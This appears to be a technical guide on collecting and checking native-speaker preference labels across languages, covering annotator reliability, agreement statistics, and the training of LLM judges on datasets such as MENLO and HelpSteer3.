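When several people judge every pair, the simplest way to combine their answers is to take the majority. This gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability from the labels alone. A computer carries it out in these steps:

1. Take the majority answer for every pair as a provisional label.
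2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the provisional label is A, and how often when it is B.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of A are:

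(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

The method therefore gives A a probability of 80%, although the majority chose B.

Comparing agreement rates among three annotators can identify the best one, because the best annotator would agree with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two would agree with each other only 52% of the time. But this takes a lot of data. With 137 pairs, the average per language variety in *MENLO*, chance alone often produces a six-point gap.

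The method also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose four of five annotators come from the capital and mark down regional words that are standard elsewhere. These words decide 30 of 100 pairs, and all five annotators agree on the other 70. The majority is wrong on those 30 pairs, so the method estimates that the four are always right and the fifth is wrong 30% of the time. Repeating the steps doesn't change these estimates. Removing outliers, as Wang and colleagues do, carries the same risk.

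Gold items can reveal the error only if the person who wrote them knows the regional words. They can't resolve a real difference in taste, which the method counts as someone's mistake.

### Reasons written in English

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues required annotators to give a short English reason for each preference and to write 50 to 250 words on how helpful each answer was. A manager who doesn't read the language can still notice when a reason contradicts the label or would fit any pair. But if the reason is that a Korean sentence sounds cold, the manager has to trust the annotator.

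People who write English well enough to do this may also be more used to English phrasing than other speakers are, and so more tolerant of translationese.

Feedback on the multilingual answers in *HelpSteer3* averaged 339 characters, compared with 438 for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators had less to comment on because the prompts were easier. Annotators may also have written less because they were writing in a second language.

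The guidelines for the longer explanations required error-free grammar, no first-person statements and a set opening sentence. These rules make the explanations consistent, but they make honest work look more like a chatbot's. They also give annotators who worry about their English a reason to let a model write for them, which the guidelines forbid. It seems better to let annotators give their explanations in their own language and machine-translate them for the manager. If the explanations were recorded, a coordinator could also hear whether the speaker sounds like someone from the right region.

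### What back-translation hides

Back-translation means translating a text back into English so that someone who can't read the original can check it. It can reveal that an answer is off topic, leaves out a step or gives the wrong telephone number. It is much less useful for finding the faults of style that native speakers were hired to notice, because translation systems are designed to produce fluent English whatever the original sounds like. A stiff Hindi sentence and a natural one may come back as the same English sentence. Back-translation would probably have hidden much of the archaic wording in MMMLU.

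The Spanish *tú* and *usted* both become "you" in English, so a manager reading a translation can't see which answer is rude. A manager who overrules the annotator because the translated answers look equally good will replace a correct label with a worse one. Back-translation is safer for annotators' explanations, where content matters more than style, but a bad translation can still make a sensible reason look foolish, especially in languages that translation systems handle poorly.

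### Labels that speakers only correct

The team can also make the first set of labels itself. *Pushback in a Haystack* did this to mark phrases in which models contradicted, softened, praised or confirmed a user's false statement. Such phrases are rare in long answers, and teaching ten annotators to find them would have taken a long time. So Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the non-English answers, and the lead annotator labelled the English text. Two native speakers each of German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba then reviewed 200 lines per language in the original text, adding, removing or changing labels.

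Speakers changed some labels, but it was uncommon for both speakers of a language to reject the lead annotator's labels. They overruled the English labels more often in German and Chinese than in Hindi and Yoruba. For example, the two German speakers did not accept *bildhaft* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical") as praise. When both Hindi or both Yoruba speakers disagreed with the lead annotator, the cause was usually an oversight, such as a missed phrase, rather than a difference between the languages.

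A low correction rate could mean that the English labels were good, or that people accepted them too easily. The two speakers in each Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba pair agreed with each other more closely than the English pair did, even though the English pair had practised together and worked without suggested labels. Higher agreement is to be expected if both speakers in a pair relied on the same suggestions.

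Schroeder and colleagues tested how suggested labels affect annotators, using 410 participants. Some labelled the themes of an excerpt unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident and followed them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. In the main set of excerpts, they took between 66 and 91 seconds per item, compared with 54 without help, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The models then appeared to perform better when the researchers tested them against the assisted labels.

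If a model pre-fills the labels and native speakers only correct them, using those labels to test the model as a judge will partly compare it with its own output. A programme that wants to use pre-filled labels should first have speakers label similar pairs with and without them. If speakers choose the suggested answer 85% of the time when they can see the suggestion and 70% when they can't, the suggestion is changing their judgement, and any time saved is unlikely to be worth that.

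### False claims about language and location

Measured rates of false claims about language or location are hard to find, but there is evidence that people's descriptions of their own skills are a poor guide to their work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" in English text was singular or plural. The researchers excluded 23 of the 41 workers (56%) for inattention and poor work. Local annotators, who were right 80.8% of the time, did better than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English. The crowd workers may not have lied about their skills, since a real expert can also be careless.

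A short voice call with a coordinator will catch most people who can't speak the language. It won't stop a fluent speaker from later passing the account to someone else, so the programme should repeat the call occasionally. The programme can also compare an annotator's stated location with their time zone, payment country and IP address. People travel and use VPNs, so the programme should ask an annotator about a mismatch before banning them.

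### Annotators who ask a chatbot

There is much more evidence about workers who use AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. That figure doesn't measure how many workers used models. On that question, the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of workers used models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey of researchers said they had used AI to answer parts of it.

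The most common signs of AI use were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the 44 researchers. Only five used automatic detectors, which are unreliable. Of the 31 who had taken precautions, 68% warned workers against using AI, 61% included attention checks, 32% disabled copying and pasting, and 19% added tests to keep out bots. All 31 still saw AI use, but this doesn't show that the precautions are useless, because researchers who prevented it successfully would not be in this group.

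Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference labels than in written work, because a click has no writing style to examine. A worker can photograph the two answers with a phone, ask a chatbot which is better and click on its choice. Disabling copy and paste won't prevent this, and gold items may not catch it, because a good model will get many of them right.

Checks based on agreement could reward annotators who secretly copy a language model's labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated annotation tasks from 14 published papers with 165 crowd workers in the United States, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks for bots. The crowd workers still agreed less with the original human annotators than language models did. In a pool like that, someone who copied a model's labels would have looked more reliable than an honest worker. If several people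 copied the same model, the Dawid-Skene method would probably give all of them extra weight.

One possible way to catch speakers who copy a model's choices is to plant pairs on which trusted speakers and popular models are known to disagree, such as questions about local payment services. Suppose honest speakers match the model on 20% of these pairs and copiers match it on 90%. With ten such pairs, only about 0.1% of honest speakers would match the model seven or more times, compared with 99% of copiers. The team would have to replace the pairs as models improve.

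A programme should also make honest work easier by paying for the time it takes to read both answers and by not demanding polished English. It should explain to annotators that it needs their own opinions because it could get a chatbot's for a few cents. Seven of the 44 researchers in the survey had withheld payment from workers they suspected. Withholding payment is hard to justify when the only evidence is that someone's writing sounds like a machine's.

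### Who checks the trusted speaker?

Most of these checks depend on a speaker whom the team trusts but whose work it can't judge. If the team hires a second expert to check the first, it can't judge the second expert's work either.

For some items, the team can establish the right answer without relying on anyone's taste. It can take a paragraph that a respected newspaper first published in the language, machine-translate it into English and back, and ask which version reads better. A native speaker should usually prefer the original. The team should check that the original wasn't itself a translation, or it may repeat the mistake with MMMLU. It can also ask about facts that anyone can look up, such as an emergency number or the date of a public holiday. If an expert fails many of these items, the team should find out why.

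Such items can't show whether an expert has good judgement about politeness or tone. The best evidence of that is agreement between people who are unlikely to share the same habits. Two experts from different regions who have never worked together could each write gold items and answer the other's without seeing the key. If they agree on what sounds rude, they may share a prejudice, but many other speakers probably share it too. A reward model is supposed to learn what speakers prefer, so a shared prejudice matters less for tone than for facts.

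Annotators should also be able to challenge gold items. When half of an otherwise careful group fails the same item, the error is more likely to be in the item than in their answers.

### A minimum for three speakers

In a small language, a programme may find only three people who can do the work. Even if each of them is right 85% of the time, there is a 43% chance that at least one will fail the 20-item test, so it makes little sense to use it to exclude anyone. The Dawid-Skene method is also a poor choice, because two people with the same habit would outvote the third. The following checks are still practical:

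| Check | How it works | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual test | Each speaker writes ten pairs with a deliberate fault and answers the other two speakers' pairs without a key | Unclear instructions and doubtful test items |
| Independent labels | Two speakers judge each pair separately, and the third judges it if they disagree | Slips and real differences of opinion |
| Sample of agreed pairs | The third speaker also judges every tenth pair on which the first two agreed | Habits that two speakers share |
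| Repeated pairs | 5% of the work comes back weeks later with the answers swapped | Guessing and a preference for one side of the screen |
| Automatic checks | Software looks at time, position, ties and script | Rushed work |
| Outside reader | A speaker with no connection to the three judges 50 pairs once | Habits that all three share |

The speakers should take turns as the third judge, so that one person doesn't settle every dispute. If the first two judges agree on 80% of 300 pairs, the three speakers would make about 774 judgements, including the mutual test. At 12 minutes each, that is roughly 52 hours per person, plus the time to write the test pairs.

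Finding the outside reader is the hardest part. A teacher, a radio presenter or a speaker who has moved abroad might do the reading for a day's pay. If the programme can't find anyone, it should state in the dataset's documentation that three people made all the labels, and which regions they come from.

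## Measuring and comparing agreement across languages

A manager can get some idea of how far to trust preference labels from how often two native speakers agree when they judge the same pair of answers independently. Dataset papers usually publish an agreement figure, and readers tend to treat it as a measure of quality. Published figures for datasets in this field range from 0.49 to 0.965, but much of that range probably reflects how researchers measured agreement, not how well the annotators worked.

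### How the measures work

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same answer. It is easy to understand but doesn't account for chance. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Other measures correct for this by comparing the disagreement researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if people's answers had nothing to do with the items:

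agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both equal 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and a negative number when it is worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and bases the expected disagreement on how often each rater uses each option. The plain version counts every disagreement the same. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily, usually by squaring the distance between the two answers. On a scale from −3 to 3, two people who choose opposite ends are 6 apart, which counts as 36, while two who slightly prefer different answers (−1 and 1) are 2 apart, which counts as 4.

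Fleiss' kappa extends the two-rater kappa statistic to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also allows any number of raters, can be calculated when some answers are missing, and lets researchers choose how to measure the distance between two labels.

Suppose two annotators rate five answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | First annotator | Second annotator | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
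| A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences average 0.6, which is the observed disagreement. The expected disagreement for alpha is the average squared difference across all possible pairs of the ten ratings. There are 45 such pairs, and their squared differences add up to 201, an average of 4.47. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.6 / 4.47 = 0.87.

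Now suppose the same people rate five good answers and give them 5 and 5, 4 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 4, and 4 and 5. Each pair of ratings is as close together as before, but because all the ratings are 4 or 5, the expected disagreement falls to 0.56 and alpha drops to −0.08.

| Measure | Answers of mixed quality | Good answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 40% | 40% |
| Ratings within one point | 100% | 100% |
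| Fleiss' kappa | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Weighted Cohen's kappa (squared distances) | 0.86 | −0.15 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | 0.87 | −0.08 |

### What the published figures measure

| Dataset | What annotators did | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Chose the better answer and how much better it was | Weighted Cohen's kappa, after filtering | 0.857 for the multilingual part, 0.894 to 0.897 for the English parts |
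| *MENLO* | Rated both answers from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 overall, 0.79 to 0.85 by language |
| *MENLO* | Rated both answers from 1 to 5 | Ratings within one point | 80%, up from 75% in the pilot |
| *PARIKSHA* | Chose an answer or a tie | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 |
| *PARIKSHA* | Rated single answers on scales of two or three steps | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 |
| *INDOPREF* | Rated five answers from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.965 for relevance, 0.862 for fluency |

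Whitehouse and colleagues list *PARIKSHA*'s 0.54 beside their own 0.84 and conclude that *MENLO* reaches higher agreement than earlier datasets. The two numbers don't support that conclusion. The 0.54 measures agreement on choices between answers, while *MENLO*'s annotators gave ratings, so *PARIKSHA*'s 0.49 for single ratings would be a closer comparison. But the 0.49 is a Fleiss' kappa, which counts any two different ratings as full disagreement, however close they are. In the five-answer example, the same ratings produce a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 and an alpha of 0.87.

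Annotators gave the same answer 70% of the time in both of *PARIKSHA*'s tasks. Kappa is lower for the ratings than for the choices because chance agreement was higher, at roughly 41% compared with 35%. Watts and colleagues note that people generally consider a kappa above 0.45 strong, while Wang and colleagues use that word for figures above 0.8.

*INDOPREF*'s figures measure consistency between two groups of annotators. If Wiyono and colleagues averaged each group's ratings before comparing them, individual differences would have partly cancelled out, raising alpha. If individuals reached an alpha of 0.7 and each group had five people, the two averages would reach about 0.92. The answers also came from five models of different sizes, and alpha rises when answers vary widely in quality. The researchers warn that they had few annotators from a narrow range of backgrounds, so the high agreement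 may partly reflect the annotators' similarity.

*Samiksha* has far more repeated judgements than *INDOPREF*. Two people judged each of 30,510 single answers and 54,009 comparisons. Bhat and colleagues describe the agreement by ranking the models separately with each set of judgements. The top three models were the same in both rankings, but the rankings differed moderately in the middle.

This shows that the top of the ranking is stable, but individual labels could still be unreliable. Suppose two people each pick the better model's answer 65% of the time. They would agree with each other on only about 55% of pairs, but over thousands of comparisons both would put the same model first. That is enough for a leaderboard, whereas a reward model has to learn from the individual labels.

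### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

Agreement can depend as much on the question people answer as on their language. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Hindi, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 for judgments of fluency, 0.54 for guesses about whether a person or a model wrote the text, and 0.46 for judgments of coherence.

High agreement on ratings also doesn't guarantee agreement on preferences. Suppose one *MENLO* annotator rates two answers 4 and 5, and another rates them 5 and 4. Their ratings of each answer differ by only one point, but they prefer opposite answers. A team that plans to train on preferences should calculate agreement on preferences too.

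In *MENLO*, the ranking of the four quality dimensions by agreement depends on the measure. Tone has the highest alpha (0.86) but the smallest share of ratings within one point (77%). Fluency has the lowest alpha (0.82), although 82% of its ratings are within one point. This is probably because tone ratings were more spread out (standard deviation 1.35, compared with 1.11 for fluency), which raises the expected disagreement.

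*MENLO*'s two overall figures, 80% of ratings within one point of each other and an alpha of 0.84, are also hard to reconcile. The other 20% of ratings differ by at least two points, or at least 4 when squared, so the observed disagreement must average at least 0.8. The ratings' standard deviation of 1.20 implies an expected disagreement of about 2.9. With squared distances, alpha could then be no higher than about 0.72. Whitehouse and colleagues may have measured distance differently or used different annotations for the two calculations, and it is worth finding out which before relying on the 0.84.

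The looser measure rose from 75% in a five-language pilot to 80% in the final 47-language dataset, but because the set of languages changed, the rise doesn't show how much the redesigned task helped. For judgements of factual accuracy about local matters, the figure stayed at 78%. Italian fell from 79% to 71% on localized tone, which could be partly chance because the pilot had only about 40 such prompts per language. However, Italian also has one of the lowest alphas for localized tone (0.77), which is a reason to look more closely at its guidelines and annotators.

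### The lower figure for HelpSteer3's multilingual part

*HelpSteer3-Preference* allows a fairer comparison because Wang and colleagues used the same scale, measure and filtering rule throughout. Agreement was 0.857 in the multilingual part and about 0.04 higher in the three English parts. This gap does not by itself show that the multilingual annotators were less reliable.

Their labels, however, cluster closer to a tie, which lowers kappa even if people disagree by the same amount. The published standard deviations make it possible to estimate how much of the gap this explains. Expected disagreement is roughly twice the square of the standard deviation, and multiplying it by one minus kappa gives the observed disagreement:

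| Part | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preferences | Estimated average squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.04 | 0.87 |
| Science | 0.894 | 2.06 | 0.90 |
| Coding | 0.897 | 1.92 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 0.857 | 1.70 | 0.83 |

By this estimate, the multilingual annotators disagreed about as much as the others. The estimates are rough, and probably a little low, because the standard deviations seem to describe the final labels rather than the individual annotations. They still suggest that the lower kappa comes mostly from the narrower spread of preferences.

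The multilingual labels may still be less useful. If most preferences are slight, a disagreement of the same size is more likely to reverse the label. Kappa should be lower in that case, but it can't show why the preferences were slight.

### What filtering does to agreement

All of these kappas are based on filtered data. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest annotations for each pair and dropped any pair where those three spanned more than two points.

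Suppose five annotators rate a pair of answers −2, −1, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second. The three closest ratings are 1, 1 and 2, so the rule discards both ratings that favour the first answer. The remaining ratings average 1.33, which rounds to 1, and the pair enters training as a slight preference for the second answer.

Without the filter, the average would be 0.2, which rounds to 0, so the pair would not enter training. The filter also reduces the average squared disagreement on this pair from 5.4 to 0.67. Anyone who saw only the three remaining annotations would think the annotators had agreed on the better answer.

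Discarding outlying annotations raises kappa, and the effect would be extreme with only two options. If five annotators chose at random, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three that agree most would give a kappa of 1. The six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If a pair has only three annotations, there are no outliers to discard, but dropping pairs with a wide spread still raises kappa.

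Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to filtering, as well as to strict recruitment and quality control. Filtering has a sensible purpose, since a tired annotator can reverse a label by clicking the wrong end of the scale. But the 0.857 figure measures agreement among the annotations that remained after filtering, not how often two of the project's annotators would agree on a new pair. Researchers should report agreement before and after filtering, along with how many annotations and pairs the filter removed.

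### Do speakers of smaller languages agree less?

The published figures don't show lower agreement in languages with less written material online, although it seems reasonable to expect it. Spelling in these languages may be less standardized, qualified annotators may be harder to find, and models may write poorly in them.

In *MENLO*, average agreement is highest for Swahili and Gujarati, at 0.85, and lowest for Czech, Russian and European Spanish, at 0.79. Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Nepali, Swahili, Tagalog and Urdu together average 0.83, compared with 0.80 for French, German, Italian and European Spanish. Watts and colleagues also found similar agreement on single ratings across all ten languages in *PARIKSHA*, including Hindi and Odia.

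Agreement differs little between languages in *MENLO*, and each language has only about 34 prompts per quality dimension. Agreement can vary more between dimensions within a language than between languages. In Australian English, alpha is 0.73 for fluency and 0.89 for tone, a gap of 0.16, while the highest and lowest language averages differ by only 0.06.

High agreement in Swahili or Gujarati may also reflect differences between the models more than anything about the annotators. If some models write a language well and others write it badly, the ratings will spread out and alpha will rise. *Samiksha* has some evidence of such differences. In its single ratings, the best and worst models differed by 0.73 points in Assamese and 0.4 in Indian English. Bhat and colleagues generally found larger gaps in languages with fewer digital resources, although Kannada, with a gap of 0.17, was an exception.

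A small pool of annotators can raise agreement too. If a programme finds only four speakers of a language and they all went to the same university, they may agree more than a broad sample of Hindi speakers would. The higher agreement would make their labels look better, even though they represent fewer people.

None of these datasets settles the question for very small languages. Gujarati and Swahili each have tens of millions of speakers, and *MENLO* covers widely used languages. To test the claim properly, a team would need to use the same models, rating scale and kinds of prompt in every language, recruit similarly varied annotators, and calculate agreement before filtering. It should also publish the spread of ratings.

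### Is disagreement a mistake?

Wang and colleagues drop pairs with a wide spread because they think the task was too subjective or annotators missed something important. An annotator who prefers a warmer tone hasn't made a mistake, unlike one who overlooked a wrong date.

The case for treating disagreement as error is that annotators make many mistakes, and a reward model can't distinguish careless labels from considered ones. Clearer instructions can also reduce disagreement, as *MENLO*'s redesigned task seems to have done. If people disagree because they understood the question differently, their conflicting labels reflect that confusion rather than a diversity of preferences.

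However, removing minority votes can exclude a group of speakers, just as the Dawid-Skene method can count a regional minority's judgements as errors. If the votes of −2 and −1 in the example above came from Taipei and the other three from Beijing, the filter would discard the Taiwanese view. If this happened to many pairs, the published kappa would rise.

Some disagreements in the Indian projects could be of this kind. In *Samiksha*'s sample of answers judged by two annotators, disagreement was highest in finance. When a Malayalam speaker asked where to apply for a safe home loan, one annotator rated the answer high for trust and local relevance, and the other rated it low. They may have had different experiences with banks, or one may have read the answer more carefully. We can't tell which from their scores alone.

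*PARIKSHA*'s annotators agreed less when they compared answers to cultural questions (a kappa of 0.50) than when they compared answers to health and finance questions (0.57). This could reflect real differences between regions and families, but cultural facts may also be harder to check. The difference almost disappeared when annotators rated single answers (0.47 and 0.49), so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

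Repeated items provide a better clue to whether disagreement comes only from random slips. When *PARIKSHA* repeated pairs with the answers swapped, the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. If disagreement came only from random slips, and each annotator picked the right answer 82% of the time, any two annotators would agree on about 70% of pairs, as they did in *PARIKSHA*. But a majority of three would give the same verdict on a repeated pair only about 84% of the time, which is below the observed rate.

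The higher observed figure suggests that some of the disagreement was stable, with people who differed the first time tending to differ in the same way again. This isn't proof, because the calculation ignores ties and annotators may have remembered some pairs. We also can't tell from it whether the stable differences came from dialect, taste or a lasting misunderstanding of the guidelines.

A programme can separate these causes by repeating some items and recording where annotators come from:

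| Cause of disagreement | When the same person judges the pair again | When people from one region judge it | When people from different regions judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | The answer often changes | They disagree | They disagree about as much |
| Dialect or local knowledge | The answer stays the same | They mostly agree | They disagree more |
| Personal taste | The answer stays the same | They disagree | They disagree about as much |

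An annotator's misunderstanding can look like a preference because the annotator repeats it consistently. Asking annotators to explain their choices will often show which it is. For questions of fact, the programme should check the answer instead of counting annotators' votes.

If people from the same region agree on 85% of pairs and people from different regions agree on 70%, 100 same-region and 100 cross-region comparisons are usually enough to detect the gap. They wouldn't reliably detect a gap of five percentage points. Three annotations on a single pair can't show whether the disagreement is regional, so the programme has to look for patterns across many pairs.

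### What individual annotations make possible

A programme can do this analysis only if it keeps the individual annotations, with their identifiers and regions. If it keeps only one label from five annotations, nobody can recover the original split. Whitehouse and colleagues combine ratings for their own experiments, but note that future work could use the separate annotations for pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values and preferences.

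Keeping the individual annotations also lets a team train on the size of the majority. If three of five people prefer the second answer, the team can set the Bradley-Terry target to 60% instead of treating that answer as the certain winner. The best score gap for the pair is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With a single label and no other data, training would keep widening the gap.

A 60% majority for the second answer can arise in very different ways. Speakers everywhere may be divided 60 to 40, or 60% of the annotators may come from a region where 90% prefer the second answer and the rest from one where only 15% do. If the regions differ like this, the right score gap in favor of the second answer would be about 2.2 for the first region and −1.7 for the other, so a reward model that learned a gap of 0.41 would be wrong for both.

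If the team knows the regions, it can include the user's location in the prompt or train separate judges. It can also use one judge for everyone and choose how much weight to give each region. Choosing those weights is partly a political decision, and a team that uses a filter to discard outliers makes it without discussing it.

Individual annotations also let the team remove a person's work and recalculate the labels if a coordinator later finds that the person copied a chatbot's answers. Other researchers can use them to apply the same agreement measure to several datasets, which would remove at least one obstacle to comparing them. Where the records could identify someone, as in a small language community, the programme could publish the number of votes for each answer and share the full records only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

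## Training a judge on the labels and testing what changed

Native speakers often disagree about the same pair of answers, so no judge can match every label. A fairer standard is whether a judge agrees with native speakers about as often as they agree with one another. Some judges nearly meet that standard without training on native labels, while others fall far short.

### How untrained judges compare with native speakers

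For *PARIKSHA*, Watts and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the same answers in ten Indian languages as Karya's workers, with similar instructions. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

| Task | Workers with one another | Workers with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between two answers, cultural questions only | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Rating one answer, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |
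| Rating one answer, cultural questions only | 0.47 | 0.24 |

When choosing between two answers, GPT-4 agreed with the workers nearly as often as another worker did. Its agreement fell much further behind when it rated answers one at a time, most of all in Bengali and Odia. It gave higher marks than the workers and often missed invented facts and grammatical mistakes. Leniency matters less in a comparison because it benefits both answers.

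The figures probably make GPT-4 look a little better than it is, since they seem to compare it with the workers' combined verdict, which is more reliable than one person's. If each worker picked the right answer 82% of the time, two workers would agree on 70% of pairs, but a worker would agree with the majority of three others on about 77%. A judge as accurate as one worker should therefore agree with the combined verdict more often than workers agree with one another.

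GPT-4 was better at ranking whole models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.76 for comparisons and 0.65 for single ratings. The lowest figure was 0.43, for single ratings in Bengali, where GPT-4 and the workers put about 72% of model pairs in the same order. GPT-4 also ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher, on average, than the workers did.

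*Samiksha* repeated the exercise with four newer judges: Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2, Gemma-3-27B and the Indian model Sarvam-M. Their overall ranking of models agreed only weakly with the human ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.27). Yet the judges agreed with one another on 92% of comparisons, so a team that took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been far too confident.

This doesn't mean judges have become worse since GPT-4. *PARIKSHA* included models that could barely write some of the languages, which made ranking easy. In *Samiksha*, the best and worst models were only 0.25 points apart in the human ratings, so small differences in taste could reorder the list. The judges also saw only the question and the answer, while the annotators could draw on local knowledge. The team recognized that the judges could not meaningfully assess local relevance, but asked them to do so anyway to keep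 the task the same. When asked how far they would trust an answer, the judges mostly chose "after checking", whichever model had written it, while the human annotators distinguished more between models.

### Putting human ratings in the instructions

The simplest way to adjust a judge is to show it some labelled examples before it starts. The *Samiksha* team did this for single ratings with two of its judges, Sarvam-M and Qwen3-235B. Each judge saw one example for each available type of rating, taken from the same language and subject as the answer to be judged. The team used only examples on which both annotators had fully agreed. This method needs few labels and no training.

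Sarvam-M's ranking moved much closer to the human one. Its Kendall's tau rose by 80%, and the correlation went from not statistically significant (p > 0.19) to significant (p = 0.0138). Qwen3-235B started closer to the human ranking and improved only slightly.

If the test covered the 14 models that people had rated, Sarvam-M's tau must have risen from about 0.27 to about 0.49, which means it ordered 68 of the 91 pairs of models as the human annotators did, up from 58. GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth in Sarvam-M's ranking, though the annotators had put it last.

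A reward model has to choose between two answers, and a better ranking doesn't show that the judge improved at this. Whitehouse and colleagues tried something similar on *MENLO*, where they gave eight judges three graded examples before each answer, which the judges graded one at a time. Qwen3-4B's grades came closer to the human ones, but they implied the right preference in 39.4% of pairs, compared with 40.5% without examples, so the examples may mainly have taught it how strictly to grade. When it saw both answers at once, with no examples, it chose correctly in 57.1% of pairs.

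A team that uses this method should keep the example items out of the test. It should also try examples rated by English speakers for comparison, because any set of sensible ratings might make a lenient judge stricter.

### Two ways to train on the same labels

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained two judges on *MENLO*'s labels: Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers, and Llama4-Scout, a larger one that doesn't. Of the 4,675 pairs they had for training, they set aside 232 to choose the best version of each judge. They tested the judges on another 1,766 pairs. They kept all translations of a prompt template on the same side of the split, so a judge could not do well by memorizing a question it had seen in another language.

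The judge sees both answers and grades each from 1 to 5. Its grades imply a win for one answer or a tie, and the judge counts as correct if the human grades imply the same result. Random guessing among the three outcomes would be correct a third of the time.

In supervised training, the model learns to output the human grades directly, without any reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it writes an analysis and two grades, and does this eight times for each pair. A formula scores every attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely:

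reward = grade points for A + grade points for B + order bonus − missing-grade penalty − format penalty

Each part of the formula has a simple rule:

- Grade points are 1 if the judge's grade matches the human grade, 0.5 if it is one step away, and 0 otherwise.
- The order bonus is 1 if the judge's grades favour the same answer as the human grades, or if both sets of grades are tied.
- The missing-grade penalty is 1 if a grade is missing or invalid.
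- The format penalty is 0.2 if the judge doesn't lay out its reply as instructed.

Suppose annotators gave answer A a 4 and answer B a 2, and the judge follows the format:

| Judge's grades for A and B | Grade points | Order bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the bonus matters. Without it, the judge would get as many points for calling a clear difference a tie as for getting the order right. When the team gave half points for near misses but no bonus, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on preferences was 51.5%. With the bonus but no half points it was 60.5%, and with both it was 60.0%. The team kept both because the judge then predicted the grades themselves better.

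The choice of training method mattered as much as the labels:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Supervised | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 61.1% |

Supervised training made Qwen3-4B worse, probably because it taught the model to skip its usual reasoning. Models trained this way tended to copy the placeholder text from their instructions, "Your analysis and reasoning here", instead of writing an analysis. If a judge doesn't improve, the team should therefore try another training method before blaming the annotators.

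After reinforcement learning, both judges did better than GPT-4.1, the best of the untrained judges at 59.2%. Llama4-Scout's gain of 6.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-4B's gain of 2.9 points is less certain than it would be with 1,766 independent test pairs, because the pairs come from only about 40 templates, each translated into many languages.

Whitehouse and colleagues describe their best judge as on a par with human annotators, on weak evidence. The judge's Krippendorff's alpha with the human grades was about 0.90, above the 0.84 among the annotators. But the untrained Qwen3-4B also reached 0.84 while getting 43% of preferences wrong. A better test would measure how often one annotator's grades imply the same preference as the other annotators' combined grades, then compare the judge's accuracy with that figure.

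### Where the labels helped

The average gain hides large differences between the qualities that annotators judged. The table shows preference accuracy for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on different parts of the data:

| Quality judged | Untrained | All languages and qualities | All languages, this quality only | English only, all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 55.9% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 55.3% |
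| Tone | 66.8% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| Localized tone | 60.5% | 67.6% | 66.7% | 57.4% |
| Localized factuality | 42.9% | 38.9% | 42.1% | 41.9% |

Fluency and localized tone improved by six or seven points. A programme would most want native speakers to rate these qualities, and a judge can plausibly learn them from examples. If Thai annotators keep marking down overly formal replies to a friend, the judge can mark down similar replies in new conversations.

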